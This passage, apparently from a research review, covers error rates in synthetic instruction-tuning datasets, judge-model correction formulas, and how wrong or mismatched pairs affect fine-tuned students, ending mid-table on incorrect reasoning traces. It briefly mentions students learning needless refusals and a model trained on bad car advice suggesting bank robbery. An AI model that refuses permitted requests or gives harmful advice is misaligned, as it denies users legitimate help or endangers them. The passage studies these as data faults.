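Here $f$ is the share of pairs flagged as wrong. The sensitivity $s_e$ is the share of wrong pairs that the judge flags, and the specificity $s_p$ is the share of right pairs that it passes. Solving for $e$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula from disease testing that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models:

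$$\hat e = \frac{f + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

*RV-Syn* (2025) has the numbers for a worked example. It used GPT-4o to judge pairs from several synthetic mathematics datasets, after first testing GPT-4o on benchmark problems with known answers. Wrong solutions made up 23.39% of that test, and GPT-4o flagged 21.50 of those 23.39 points, so $s_e$ is 0.919. Correct solutions made up the other 76.61%, and it passed 72.36 of those points, so $s_p$ is 0.9445. In a dataset called ScaleQuest, GPT-4o flagged 5.6% of the pairs for a faulty problem and 8.0% for a faulty solution, or 13.6% altogether. The corrected rate is

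$$\hat e = \frac{0.136 + 0.9445 - 1}{0.919 + 0.9445 - 1} \approx 0.093$$

or about 9.3%. Here the correction lowers the rate because nine in ten pairs are right, and even a small share of false alarms among so many adds up.

The same correction gives an impossible error rate of −3.8% on *RV-Syn*'s own dataset, where GPT-4o flagged 2.3% of the pairs. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5.5% of correct solutions on the benchmark, more than the total share it flagged here, so its false-alarm rate can't have been the same on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration across models assumes the judge behaves the same way each time. Reusing it across datasets requires the same assumption. It is safer to estimate $s_e$ and $s_p$ from human labels on a few hundred of the dataset's own pairs.

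The formula also becomes unstable with a weak judge, because the denominator gets close to zero. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 flags 20% of a dataset. The corrected rate is 11% if the judge's specificity is 0.85, but 5% if it is 0.82 and 17% if it is 0.88. Estimating specificity to within three points takes several hundred pairs that humans have labeled correct.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes an alternative that starts from the human labels:

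$$\hat e = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{cal}})$$

The first term is the error rate people found in the calibration sample. The term in brackets is the judge's error rate on the rest of the data minus its rate on that sample, and the analyst chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the random variation in the estimate. If people find errors in 12% of 300 pairs, and the judge flags 15% of those 300 but 18% of the rest, then with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is 15%. A useless judge does little harm because $\lambda$ is then close to zero, so the estimate stays close to the rate people found.

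No correction can help when the judge can't detect a kind of error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found only about a fifth of the defect patterns in conversations with customer-transaction agents. As a rough illustration, it calculates that when such a judge reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate is between 29% and 56%. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations. That could mean that the data is clean or that the judge can't detect the defects, and only human labels can show which.

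### What audits found in the datasets of 2022 to 2024

Honovich and colleagues showed OpenAI's text-davinci-002 three example tasks and had it write a fourth, including the input. The same model then wrote the output in a second call. This produced 68,478 records, and the audit sampled 200 of them. The full dataset has about 240,000 records because a model later reworded the instructions, and each reworded version kept the original input and output. A wrong output therefore appears three or four times in the full dataset, and the audit did not cover any new errors that the rewording introduced.

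Of the 87 faulty records, 9 had an incomprehensible instruction, 35 had an input that didn't match the task, and 43 had a wrong output. Each record is counted under only one fault. If the annotators chose the first fault they came to, 156 records had a sound instruction and input, and text-davinci-002 answered 113 of those correctly (72%). This is about the same as the 68% to 76% for GPT-3 in Self-Instruct.

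Das and colleagues used one rubric to label 800 records, 200 each from Unnatural Instructions, Self-Instruct, the cleaned Alpaca and GPT-4-LLM, a set of Alpaca-style data generated by GPT-4. The rubric combined Honovich and colleagues' three faults with a fourth, for outputs that are inconsistent with the instruction. In one such record, the instruction asks for neighbouring countries, one per line, and the output is "(a)". They reported error rates close to 50% for Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct, in line with the original audits. Their totals are less certain, because they later mention "over 500" records, rather than 800, with more than 100 errors.

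Errors were more common in closed questions, which have one specific answer, than in open ones, which invite exploration or invention. Grading may explain part of the difference, because annotators can check a sum or a date but will accept almost any fluent description of a rose. A dataset's overall error rate depends on its mix of the two types, so the rate for closed questions is more relevant to someone training a model to answer factual questions.

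Das and colleagues also say that the models never acknowledged uncertainty about the correct output. This can only be true of uncertainty about an answer, not about a missing input, because their own examples include the reply about the missing photo and another that points out missing sentences. The result is still worrying for closed questions, because the wrong answers come without any warning.

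They then tested how such errors affect a student model. They took 10,000 records each from the cleaned Alpaca dataset and two human-written datasets, Dolly and Super-Natural Instructions, and corrupted half of the records in each set. A script changed "True" to "False" and replaced numbers with random ones, and GPT-4 rewrote longer outputs to make them wrong. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the clean and corrupted versions and tested it on 1,000 examples from FLAN 2021, a human-written collection. They single out Super-Natural Instructions as the dataset where corruption made the student worse.

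A test like this could easily miss damage in the other two, because its scores measure word overlap and similarity with a reference answer. Changing "True" to "False" replaces an entire short answer, but a long answer with one false fact keeps nearly all its words. A student could learn to put false facts into long answers and lose very few points.

Comparing uncorrupted datasets also gives mixed results. Students trained on 10,000 records from each dataset had word-overlap scores on FLAN 2021 of 0.139 for Dolly, 0.121 for the cleaned Alpaca, 0.081 for Super-Natural Instructions and 0.051 for Self-Instruct. Das and colleagues write that both human-written datasets beat both synthetic ones, but by these scores the cleaned Alpaca beat Super-Natural Instructions. The cleaned Alpaca came first on a second test with more open-ended requests, scoring 0.191 against Dolly's 0.085. Self-Instruct,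 which has an error rate near 50%, did poorly on both tests. The datasets differ in style and subject as well as in errors, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the errors. In 50 test answers that Das and colleagues read, the students trained on synthetic data made up significantly more facts.

Better models had already cut some kinds of error by 2024. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, compared 100 Japanese records that GPT-4 wrote directly with 100 from a machine translation of Alpaca. In 30 of the translated records, the text didn't work as an instruction or the answer didn't follow it, compared with 6 of GPT-4's. Clumsy or unnatural Japanese was about equally common, at 28 and 27 records. Sun and colleagues deliberately didn't check whether the answers were true, so the 6% doesn't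 count well-formed false answers and isn't comparable to the error rates in the other audits.

### What audits found in 2025 and 2026

In most recent human audits, 2% to 18% of items were faulty. Wu and colleagues' programming tasks are typical, as 12.7% of the 150 checked had a wrong solution. The chain had already discarded more than a third of its tasks before this check, so the raw error rate was presumably higher.

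Tool-use data shows why one figure per dataset isn't enough. *When2Call* (2025), which covers when a model should call a tool and when it should ask a question or decline, judged 94% of 150 synthetic answers good, but only 82% of 100 synthetic questions. Writing a question that the available tool can't answer is difficult, and the model occasionally wrote one that the tool could answer. The stored refusal is then wrong, even though it is what the response writer was required to produce. The researchers read samples after each prompt change and adjusted the prompts accordingly, so fresh samples might do slightly worse.

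In *Agent-R²*, 14 of 100 tasks only partly matched the workflow they should have followed. Some replaced a causal analysis with simple descriptive calculations, and others left out a cross-check or a requested file. All 14 were on the right topic, so a judge that checked only for relevance would have passed them.

*FormalRx* reports the lowest error rate, with 4 of 200 synthetic examples mislabeled. Its generator works from a list of 28 error types and writes a faulty statement to match. The label comes first, as it did for classification tasks in Self-Instruct, so there is no separate answering step that could introduce a mismatch. Most of the four mislabeled examples were borderline cases between similar error types.

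For questions about images, *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) gives an average score instead of an error rate. Three of its authors rated 200 examples from 1 to 3, and answer correctness averaged 2.78. Between 11% of the ratings (if every imperfect one was a 1) and 22% (if every one was a 2) were therefore imperfect. For the examples with synthetic images, the question and answer fitted the image's description (2.84) better than they fitted the image itself (2.66), so the image generator, a third model in the chain, was the least reliable step.

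Error rates vary most in mathematics. *RV-Syn* used GPT-4o to judge 1,000 pairs from each dataset, and the share flagged ranged from 2.3% for *RV-Syn*'s own data to 13.6% for ScaleQuest. A dataset with fewer flawed problems could still have more wrong solutions. GPT-4o flagged 0.9% of problems and 10.6% of solutions in Mammoth2, which takes its problems from web pages, compared with 5.6% of problems and 8.0% of solutions in ScaleQuest, which has a small model write problems from scratch.

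These figures may not describe the published answers. To compare the problems fairly, *RV-Syn* had one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, write new answers for every dataset, and the judged pairs apparently contain those. The figures are also probably too low. *RV-Syn* also compares the small model's answers with the most common of eight answers from a model ten times its size. The two disagreed on 24% of the problems in ScaleQuest and 18% of those in MathScale, another of the datasets, while GPT-4o flagged only 13.6% and 6.5%. The larger model must be wrong in some of these cases, and some problems may have no clear answer, but GPT-4o probably missed a good number of errors too.

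Error rates are far higher for harder problems. *Heimdall* (2025) describes a model trained through reinforcement learning to check mathematical solutions. The model was tested on 8,192 pairs from NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000. All 8,192 came from a synthetic part of the collection, written in the style of American mathematics competitions. The model checked each pair eight times and rejected close to half of the pairs every time. *Heimdall* reports a manual check of ten of these rejected pairs, all of which were wrong. With only ten checked, the true share of wrong pairs among those rejected every time could be as low as 74%. Even then, about a third of the whole sample would be wrong, before counting any bad pairs that the model accepted.

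One of the rejected pairs asks for the probability that a randomly jumping rabbit leaves a rectangle through the top or bottom. None of the five options is correct, but the solution reaches one of them by using a wrong value in its equations. As in the example of the ferry with no departure time, the instruction is flawed and the response conceals the flaw. *Heimdall* reports that NuminaMath's makers found that this part of the data slightly hurt performance, and that they planned to remove all the synthetic problems until they could generate them reliably.

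*RV-Syn* reports that 0.6% of problems and 5.5% of solutions in NuminaMath as a whole are faulty. This result and the earlier one can both be correct, since they cover different parts of the collection, apparently with different answers, and use different judges. A rate therefore means little when only the dataset is named.

Factual advice is also prone to errors. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, the error rate rises from 27.5% to 40% when it includes less certain errors, such as a wrong accreditation body or an invented score cutoff. A single judge model produced both figures by checking claims against outside sources, and nobody checked its verdicts. Still, a response writer can't work out names and cutoffs by reasoning, and voting or rerunning code won't catch mistakes in them.

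The table puts the main results together. The intervals are Wilson intervals worked out from the published counts.

| Data and main generating models | Sample | What counted as a fault | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions, text-davinci-002 (Honovich and colleagues) | 200, read by people | Bad instruction, input or output | 43.5% (37–50%) |
| Alpaca in Japanese, text-davinci-003 and machine translation (Sun and colleagues) | 100, read by people | Not an instruction, or answer doesn't follow it; truth unchecked | 30% (22–40%) |
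| Japanese data, GPT-4 (Sun and colleagues) | 100, read by people | Same | 6% (3–12%) |
| Programming tasks, o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B (Wu and colleagues) | 150, read by people | Wrong solution | 12.7% (8–19%) |
| Tool-use questions (*When2Call*) | 100, read by people | Poor question | 18% (12–27%) |
| Tool-use answers (*When2Call*) | 150, read by people | Poor answer | 6% (3–11%) |
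| Office-style agent tasks (*Agent-R²*) | 100, read by people | Question only partly fits the workflow | 14% (9–22%) |
| Labelled errors in formal mathematics (*FormalRx*) | 200, read by people | Wrong label | 2% (1–5%) |
| ScaleQuest, 7B mathematics model (*RV-Syn*) | 1,000, judged by GPT-4o | Faulty problem or solution | 13.6% (12–16%), uncorrected |
| Synthetic competition problems in NuminaMath (*Heimdall*) | 8,192, judged by a trained checker | Wrong final answer or broken problem | Close to half, uncorrected |
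| Factual advice (*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*) | 40, judged by one model | Clearly false claim | 27.5% (16–43%) |

The share of faulty records has fallen from nearly half in 2022 to between 5% and 20% in most of the recent human audits. It is unclear how much of this drop comes from better models, because the recent chains filter their output before the audit, most of them cover one narrow kind of task, and several of the audits look at only one part of the pair. Applying the same rubric to unfiltered general instructions from an old model and a new one would settle the question, but none of these studies did so. Rates are still high where the task is near the limit of the responding model's ability, as with competition mathematics, or where the answer depends on specific facts.

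### Collections of errors are not samples

Researchers also build collections of faulty pairs to test error detectors, and they choose the share of errors in those collections. *MathDebugger* (2025) has 2,000 correct and 2,000 erroneous questions because its makers balanced it that way, so it does not show that half of all synthetic mathematics questions are wrong. Donkii's annotators found errors in about half of the Alpaca pairs they read, but volunteers had already altered or removed every pair the annotators read, so Alpaca's true error rate is almost certainly lower.

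A balanced collection also makes detectors look better than they will be in use. Suppose a detector flags 90% of wrong pairs and 10% of right ones. In a collection that is half errors, 90% of the pairs it flags are wrong. In a dataset with a 5% error rate, it correctly flags 4.5% of all pairs and mistakenly flags 9.5%, so deleting everything it flagged would remove about two good pairs for each bad one.

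## What a model learns when the response does not fit the instruction

How much harm mismatched pairs do depends on how many there are and whether the wrong responses resemble one another. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to produce responses in proportion to how often they occur in its data. A mistake repeated a thousand times can therefore become one of the student's most likely answers, while a thousand unrelated mistakes would each get only a tiny probability.

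### What fine-tuning aims at when some pairs are wrong

Suppose a dataset contains the ferry question many times, or many questions so similar that the student treats them alike. Write $r(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of right responses to the instruction $x$, $w(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of wrong ones, and $e$ for the error rate on that instruction. The responses in the data follow a mixture of the two:

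$$q(y \mid x) = (1-e)\,r(y \mid x) + e\,w(y \mid x)$$

Fine-tuning minimizes the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over these responses, and that average splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the responses in the data are, and training can't change it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the data's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The student with the lowest possible loss therefore gives right responses a total probability of $1-e$ and wrong ones $e$.

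Now suppose 30% of the responses to the ferry question are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over 30 different times, the student learns to give each wrong time a probability of 1% and the right answer, 10:26, a probability of 70%. If every wrong response is instead 9:86, because the 86 minutes were not converted to an hour and 26 minutes, that answer gets 30%. A student that always gives its most likely answer is right in both cases, and one that samples answers in proportion to their probability is wrong 30% of the time in both.

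The difference appears between those extremes. Developers often lower a setting called temperature, which exaggerates the differences between probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If each answer is a single token, this cuts the scattered errors from 30% to 0.6%, but the repeated error only to 15.5%.

The repeated mistake becomes the most likely answer once it makes up more than half of the responses. If the errors were instead spread evenly over 30 different wrong times, they would have to make up about 97% of the responses before any one of them was as common as the right answer. The corruption test by Das and colleagues altered half of the records and always changed "True" to "False" in them, so questions whose answer was "True" were right at the 50% threshold.

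The 50% threshold assumes a single right answer. An open-ended request has thousands of good responses, none of them very likely, so a stock phrase can become the most likely output at a much lower error rate. Suppose 90% of the responses to such requests are good and begin in 30 equally common ways, at 3% each, while the other 10% are needless refusals that all begin with the same apology. A student that picks the most likely token at each step will then start with the apology every time. Real openings are less evenly spread, but this effect is still a good reason to count identical wrong responses separately.

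The $e$ in the formula is the error rate for one kind of instruction, not for the whole dataset. The student can usually tell questions with a missing fact from complete questions. If most of the responses to the incomplete questions are wrong, the student can learn to make up the missing fact in those while still answering complete questions correctly.

A large student model trained on the data for several epochs can also memorize individual pairs. It may then repeat a wrong response to that exact instruction, regardless of how it responds to others. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a 2020 finding that neural networks learn clean patterns first and memorize wrong labels later, which is a reason to stop training early.

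### The price of random errors, and why repeated ones cost more

Learning theory gives a figure for the cost of random errors in the simplest case, a yes-or-no label that flips with probability $\eta$. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents the standard result, which Angluin and Laird published in 1988. If a candidate rule is wrong on a share $R$ of correctly labelled examples, it disagrees with the noisy labels on a share

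$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,R$$

The best rule therefore remains the best as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but its lead shrinks. With 30% of labels flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 34%. The gap between the two rules falls from ten percentage points to four, so telling them apart takes more data.

To find a rule with an error below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from a list of $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates that includes the correct one, it is enough to have

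$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. (If $\eta$ is unknown, an upper bound on it takes its place.) Compared with clean labels, the requirement grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. That is about 1.6 at 10% flipped, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. The formula guarantees success, so a real learner may manage with fewer examples, and a language model that already knows most of the task from pretraining is a long way from choosing blindly among candidate rules. The steep rise towards 50% is the part most likely to carry over.

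The guarantee depends on the flips being random. Diochnos also covers a harsher case in which an adversary can choose the questions as well as the labels. Suppose two rules differ on only one kind of question, which makes up 10% of the clean data. If the adversary replaces 9.1% of the dataset with wrongly labelled questions of that kind, right and wrong labels for it become equally common, and no learner can tell which rule is correct, however much data it has. A chain can cause the same problem by accident if it overproduces one type of task and always makes the same mistake on it.

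An arithmetic experiment supports the distinction. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model learned a task on numbers of up to ten digits, then trained for eight rounds on its own answers for numbers of 11 to 18 digits. Training then continued on 19-digit numbers with some of the answers replaced by random ones, and the model tolerated this even when 80% were replaced. Training on self-generated answers of similar accuracy, with the same amount of data and number of steps, produced a worse model. The model already had the skill for shorter numbers, so a model learning from scratch would probably tolerate less noise.

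Real mistakes are also harder to learn from than simulated ones when the task is to find names in text. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, a benchmark that compared simulated noise with errors by experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and language models. The real errors were considerably harder, and training methods designed to resist noise didn't eliminate the difference. This matters for model-written pairs because, as Kim and colleagues found, models that get a question wrong often agree on the wrong answer. An experiment that adds random errors to a dataset will probably underestimate the damage from real errors at the same rate.

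### Training on responses with no instructions

The student already knows a good deal about which responses go with which instructions before it trains on the pairs, and the mixture formula does not account for this. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much the student knows with a method they call response tuning. They replaced every instruction in LIMA, a dataset of 1,030 pairs, with an empty string and trained the student to produce the responses.

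A judge model then compared the response-tuned student with one trained normally on the same pairs, adjusting for length, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the comparisons, and a second model, OLMo-7B, won 43.7%. Without any tuning, the two models won 2.4% and 4.7%. Responses that restate the instruction don't explain the result. Just under 10% of LIMA's responses begin with a restatement, and after the researchers removed most of these, OLMo still won 43.3%.

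Hewitt and colleagues conclude that pretraining already links instructions to suitable responses. In their test, the untuned Llama-2-7B ranked an Alpaca instruction's real response above the response to a random other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after normal tuning. The untuned model still doesn't answer, because it gives even higher probability to text that isn't a response. For instance, it may follow a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe. Fine-tuning raises the probability of responses in general, and the link from pretraining makes suitable ones more likely than unsuitable ones.

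Crude changes also bring out this ability. Students trained only on grade-school math problems won 23.7% (Llama) and 30.3% (OLMo) of comparisons, and students trained only on poems won 22.9% (Llama) and 21.9% (OLMo), although the test requests were of all kinds. With no further training, Llama won 24.4% when three hand-written rules adjusted its output probabilities. The rules made the model more likely to stop as the response got longer, discouraged repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 words.

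The training responses still affect what the students write. Students trained on mathematics often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in their training data do. Students trained on chess games answered almost every request with a chess game, and had win rates of only 2.1% and 6.3%. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves. That fits the mixture formula, which gives a repeated opening a high probability, while the first words of poems or solutions vary more.

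In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) repeated the experiment on four newer models and three datasets. People rated 84% of the responses from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 acceptable and 90% of those from the 9-billion-parameter version. The researchers also mixed 100 to 500 refusals of unsafe requests into 1,000 responses, again without instructions. The students learned to refuse unsafe requests nearly as reliably as students that had seen the requests, and their rates of needless refusal did not differ much. This works partly because each refusal stated the policy behind it, so the student could use what it already knew to match the policy to a request, which would be harder with a bare apology.

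It would be a mistake to conclude that mismatched pairs are harmless. Response tuning leaves the instruction out, whereas a mismatched pair supplies an instruction and trains the student to respond to something else. If a script shuffled all the responses in a dataset, every instruction would have the same target, namely the dataset's overall mix of responses:

$$q(y \mid x) = m(y)$$

When instructions and responses are paired at random, the training target for every instruction is $m(y)$, the overall distribution of responses. A student that learned this target perfectly would ignore its instructions. Response tuning sets this target only for an empty instruction, so it doesn't directly train against the link between instructions and responses learned in pretraining. If only a share $e$ of the pairs is shuffled, the target is $(1-e)\,r(y \mid x) + e\,m(y)$, where $r(y \mid x)$ is the distribution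 of matching responses to instruction $x$. The mismatched responses differ as a whole but may share openings, so a student that samples freely would be most likely to go off topic in its first few words.

### Faulty instructions next to correct responses

Two other studies corrupted the instructions but left the responses unchanged. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter model on the human-written Super-Natural Instructions, where each task comes with a definition and worked examples. In one version, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to the list of allowed labels and removed all other definitions. In another, they kept the definitions but used worked examples with wrong answers. In both versions, the responses the model was trained to produce stayed correct.

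On new tasks, the models trained with stripped definitions did almost as well as those trained with full ones. Replacing correct examples with misleading ones made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, but at 200 the models given correct examples did slightly better. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored about three points lower on both classification and text-generation tasks when it was trained and tested with stripped definitions.

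After training on one item per task, the student's score on new classification tasks rose from 12.8% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% scored by a program that picks one of the allowed labels at random. Most of the gain came from learning to answer with an allowed label, which the student did 27% of the time before training and 97% after. With 200 items per task the score reached 52%, so the student eventually learned more than the format.

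When Kung and Peng tested Alpaca without further training, stripping the definitions lowered its score from 44.4 to 34.8 on tasks that require writing, but by only 3.4 points on classification. A classification test can therefore fail to detect that a student model isn't using its instructions.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, used larger models and about 123,000 pairs. They altered up to 100% of the instructions by shuffling, deleting, replacing, inserting or misspelling about a quarter of the words, or by dropping small words such as "the". Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.6 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU after training on entirely altered instructions and 78.1 after training on the originals. Its scores on grade-school mathematics were 82.0 and 82.3, respectively. In a separate run, they shuffled all the words in every instruction for an 8-billion-parameter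 Llama. The model's mathematics score went from 56.0 to 58.0, which is within the measurement uncertainty of about two points.

A shuffled instruction still contains all its words, and any text it refers to was left intact, so the student can often infer the task. Most of these pairs are therefore clumsily worded but not mismatched. Replacing words is more likely to cause a mismatch. In one example, a request for a "shorter" version of a paragraph became a request for a "new" one, while the response stayed the same. But only about a sixth of the altered instructions had words replaced, and not every replacement changes what the user wants.

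The benchmarks are also poor at detecting a damaged link between instruction and response. The test prompts included several worked examples, which show the student what to do even if it ignores the instruction. Before any fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 65.8 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, higher than after training on the original instructions (60.9) or the fully shuffled ones (62.3). A test on which ordinary fine-tuning lowers the score mostly measures what the model learned in pretraining. Alajrami and colleagues caution that altered instructions may become harmful for smaller models or for tasks that need precise instruction following.

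These results provide little evidence about new skills. If a company trains a student model to translate customer complaints into private product codes, the student won't have learned from pretraining which code fits which complaint. It can learn this only from the training pairs, so the mixture formula applies fully.

### Giving the student another instruction's response

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports the closest test of truly mismatched pairs. The researchers replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the target responses in three narrow tasks and scored the fine-tuned models on clean test data. They used the answer to a different question for questions about a passage, an unrelated French sentence for English-to-French translation, and the opposite label for classifying reviews as positive or negative.

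| Task and replacement | Student | None replaced | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment, opposite label (accuracy) | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Passage questions, another question's answer (word overlap) | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, unrelated sentence (BLEU, an overlap score) | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
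| | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The students always gave their most likely output, so with unlimited data and perfect training, the sentiment and passage scores should not have dropped at any of these rates. Sentiment scores fell most steeply between 30% and 40%, where the number of examples needed also rises from about 6 times to 25 times the number needed with clean data. The smaller student ended up close to the 50% it would get by guessing.

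Mismatched pairs harmed translation least. The two models scored only 18.3 and 16.6 before tuning, so fine-tuning had improved them a great deal, and they kept nearly all of that gain when 40% of the targets were unrelated sentences. The mixture formula predicts this result for scattered errors.

The passage questions don't fit as well, because their wrong answers were scattered too and the scores still fell sharply. One possible reason is that the answers are short and similar in form, so a name from another passage looks plausible, while an unrelated French sentence is clearly not a translation of the source. Chance may also play a part. Llama-2 did much worse at 30% than at 40%, which is hard to explain by the errors, and the researchers repeated only the sentiment training at 40% with other random seeds.

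They also added typing errors to the input text but left the responses unchanged. Even with errors in 40% of the inputs, Qwen2 scored 69.6 on the passage questions, slightly above its score of 68.0 without them. Together with the results for shuffled instructions, this suggests that an audit should focus more on responses that answer a different instruction than on untidy instructions. None of these experiments tested swapped responses among general chat requests, which a chain would produce if a script joined two files in the wrong order.

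### Responses that break the stated constraints

A response can be on topic and still break a constraint in the instruction, such as a word limit or a required format. A student model trained on such pairs learns that the constraint is optional. If the responses break each constraint 10% of the time, independently, a student that reproduces this rate will meet all the constraints in a three-constraint request only 73% of the time. If a script adds the constraints after the responses are written, the responses don't depend on the constraints, and the student learns to disregard them.

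Response tuning, which leaves out the instructions, also visibly harms a model's ability to meet constraints. An and colleagues used a benchmark that breaks 500 instructions down into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after normal tuning and 69% after response tuning, and Gemma-2-9B met 79% and 74%. One instruction asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. A judge comparing overall helpfulness could easily overlook these errors, but they would break a program that reads the output.

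There is little direct evidence of how training on responses that break their prompts' constraints affects a student model, but some developers already try to prevent the problem. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, the developers added constraints to existing prompts and checked every pair before fine-tuning. Code tested whether the response met the constraints, then a judge model checked for incoherent answers and for prompts that contradicted their own constraints, such as a request for a haiku of at least 300 words.

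A student can also get worse at following constraints for reasons unrelated to mismatched pairs. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) compares models before and after training on long reasoning. On IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints a program can check, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct met all the constraints in 81.0% of prompts, while s1-32B, a reasoning model built on it, did so in 58.0%. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and its reasoning version, the figures were 90.4% and 78.7%. A drop on IFEval after fine-tuning is a reason to inspect the pairs, but it doesn't prove that they are mismatched. Training a second student on the same data, with each constraint-breaking pair replaced by a sound one, would separate the two causes.

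The choice of test also matters, because a student can score well on ordinary multiple-choice questions from habit alone. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) examines instructions that conflict with a familiar task, and notes earlier findings that instruction-tuned models can fail even simple requests to change how they give an answer. Such a request might ask for the letter after the correct option in a multiple-choice question. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark that also uses instructions that go against conventions common in fine-tuning data. One of its tests gives instructions and then changes or cancels them later in the same prompt, so a student that responds to the general look of the request will get it wrong.

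## Fine-tuning on wrong answers, false facts and bad advice

A response can answer the right question in the right format and still be wrong, and the harm depends on the kind of error. Student models have learned mathematics almost as well from failed solutions as from successful ones, but a model trained on deliberately bad car-repair advice later suggested robbing a bank.

### Reasoning traces that end in a wrong answer

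Developers who train on reasoning traces usually have a model attempt each problem several times and discard the attempts with wrong final answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this filtering helps. They drew 3,000 mathematics problems at random from a collection with known answers and had Qwen3-4B attempt each one 16 times. A program checked the final answers against the known ones, yielding 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained separate student models on the two sets.

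On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on correct ones. Some of that accuracy predated training, and the improvement from incorrect traces was 94.7% of the improvement from correct ones. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups of students scored within about one percentage point of each other on average. The pattern held when a model from another family, Gemma 3, wrote the traces, and when the training problems came from science.

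Incorrect traces also helped when correct ones were scarce. A small student trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4% on the mathematics benchmarks, and adding five incorrect traces for every correct one raised this to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. Training on the larger dataset also took six times as many steps, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

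Three other teams compared correct and incorrect traces with different models:

- Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, used only 50 long traces of each kind, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview.
- Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, had small reasoning models write traces for larger students.
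- Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, included Countdown, a puzzle in which the student must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target.

The table's last column gives the improvement from incorrect traces as a share of the improvement from correct ones. The scores are percentages and are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Response writer | Student | Untrained | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Share of gain |
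|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Same | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |
| Du and colleagues, contest problems | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B | 5.4 | 19.3 | 21.2 | 114% |
| Yuan and colleagues, mathematics and science | Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7 | 50.8 | 43.8 | 65% |
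| Same | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning version | Qwen2.5-14B | 35.9 | 53.2 | 50.3 | 83% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning version | Qwen2.5-32B | 38.9 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 81% |
| Chandra and colleagues, MATH | Gemma-2-27B-IT | Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 23 | 19 | 64% |
| Same, Countdown | Gemma-2-27B-IT | Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 36 | 16 | 44% |

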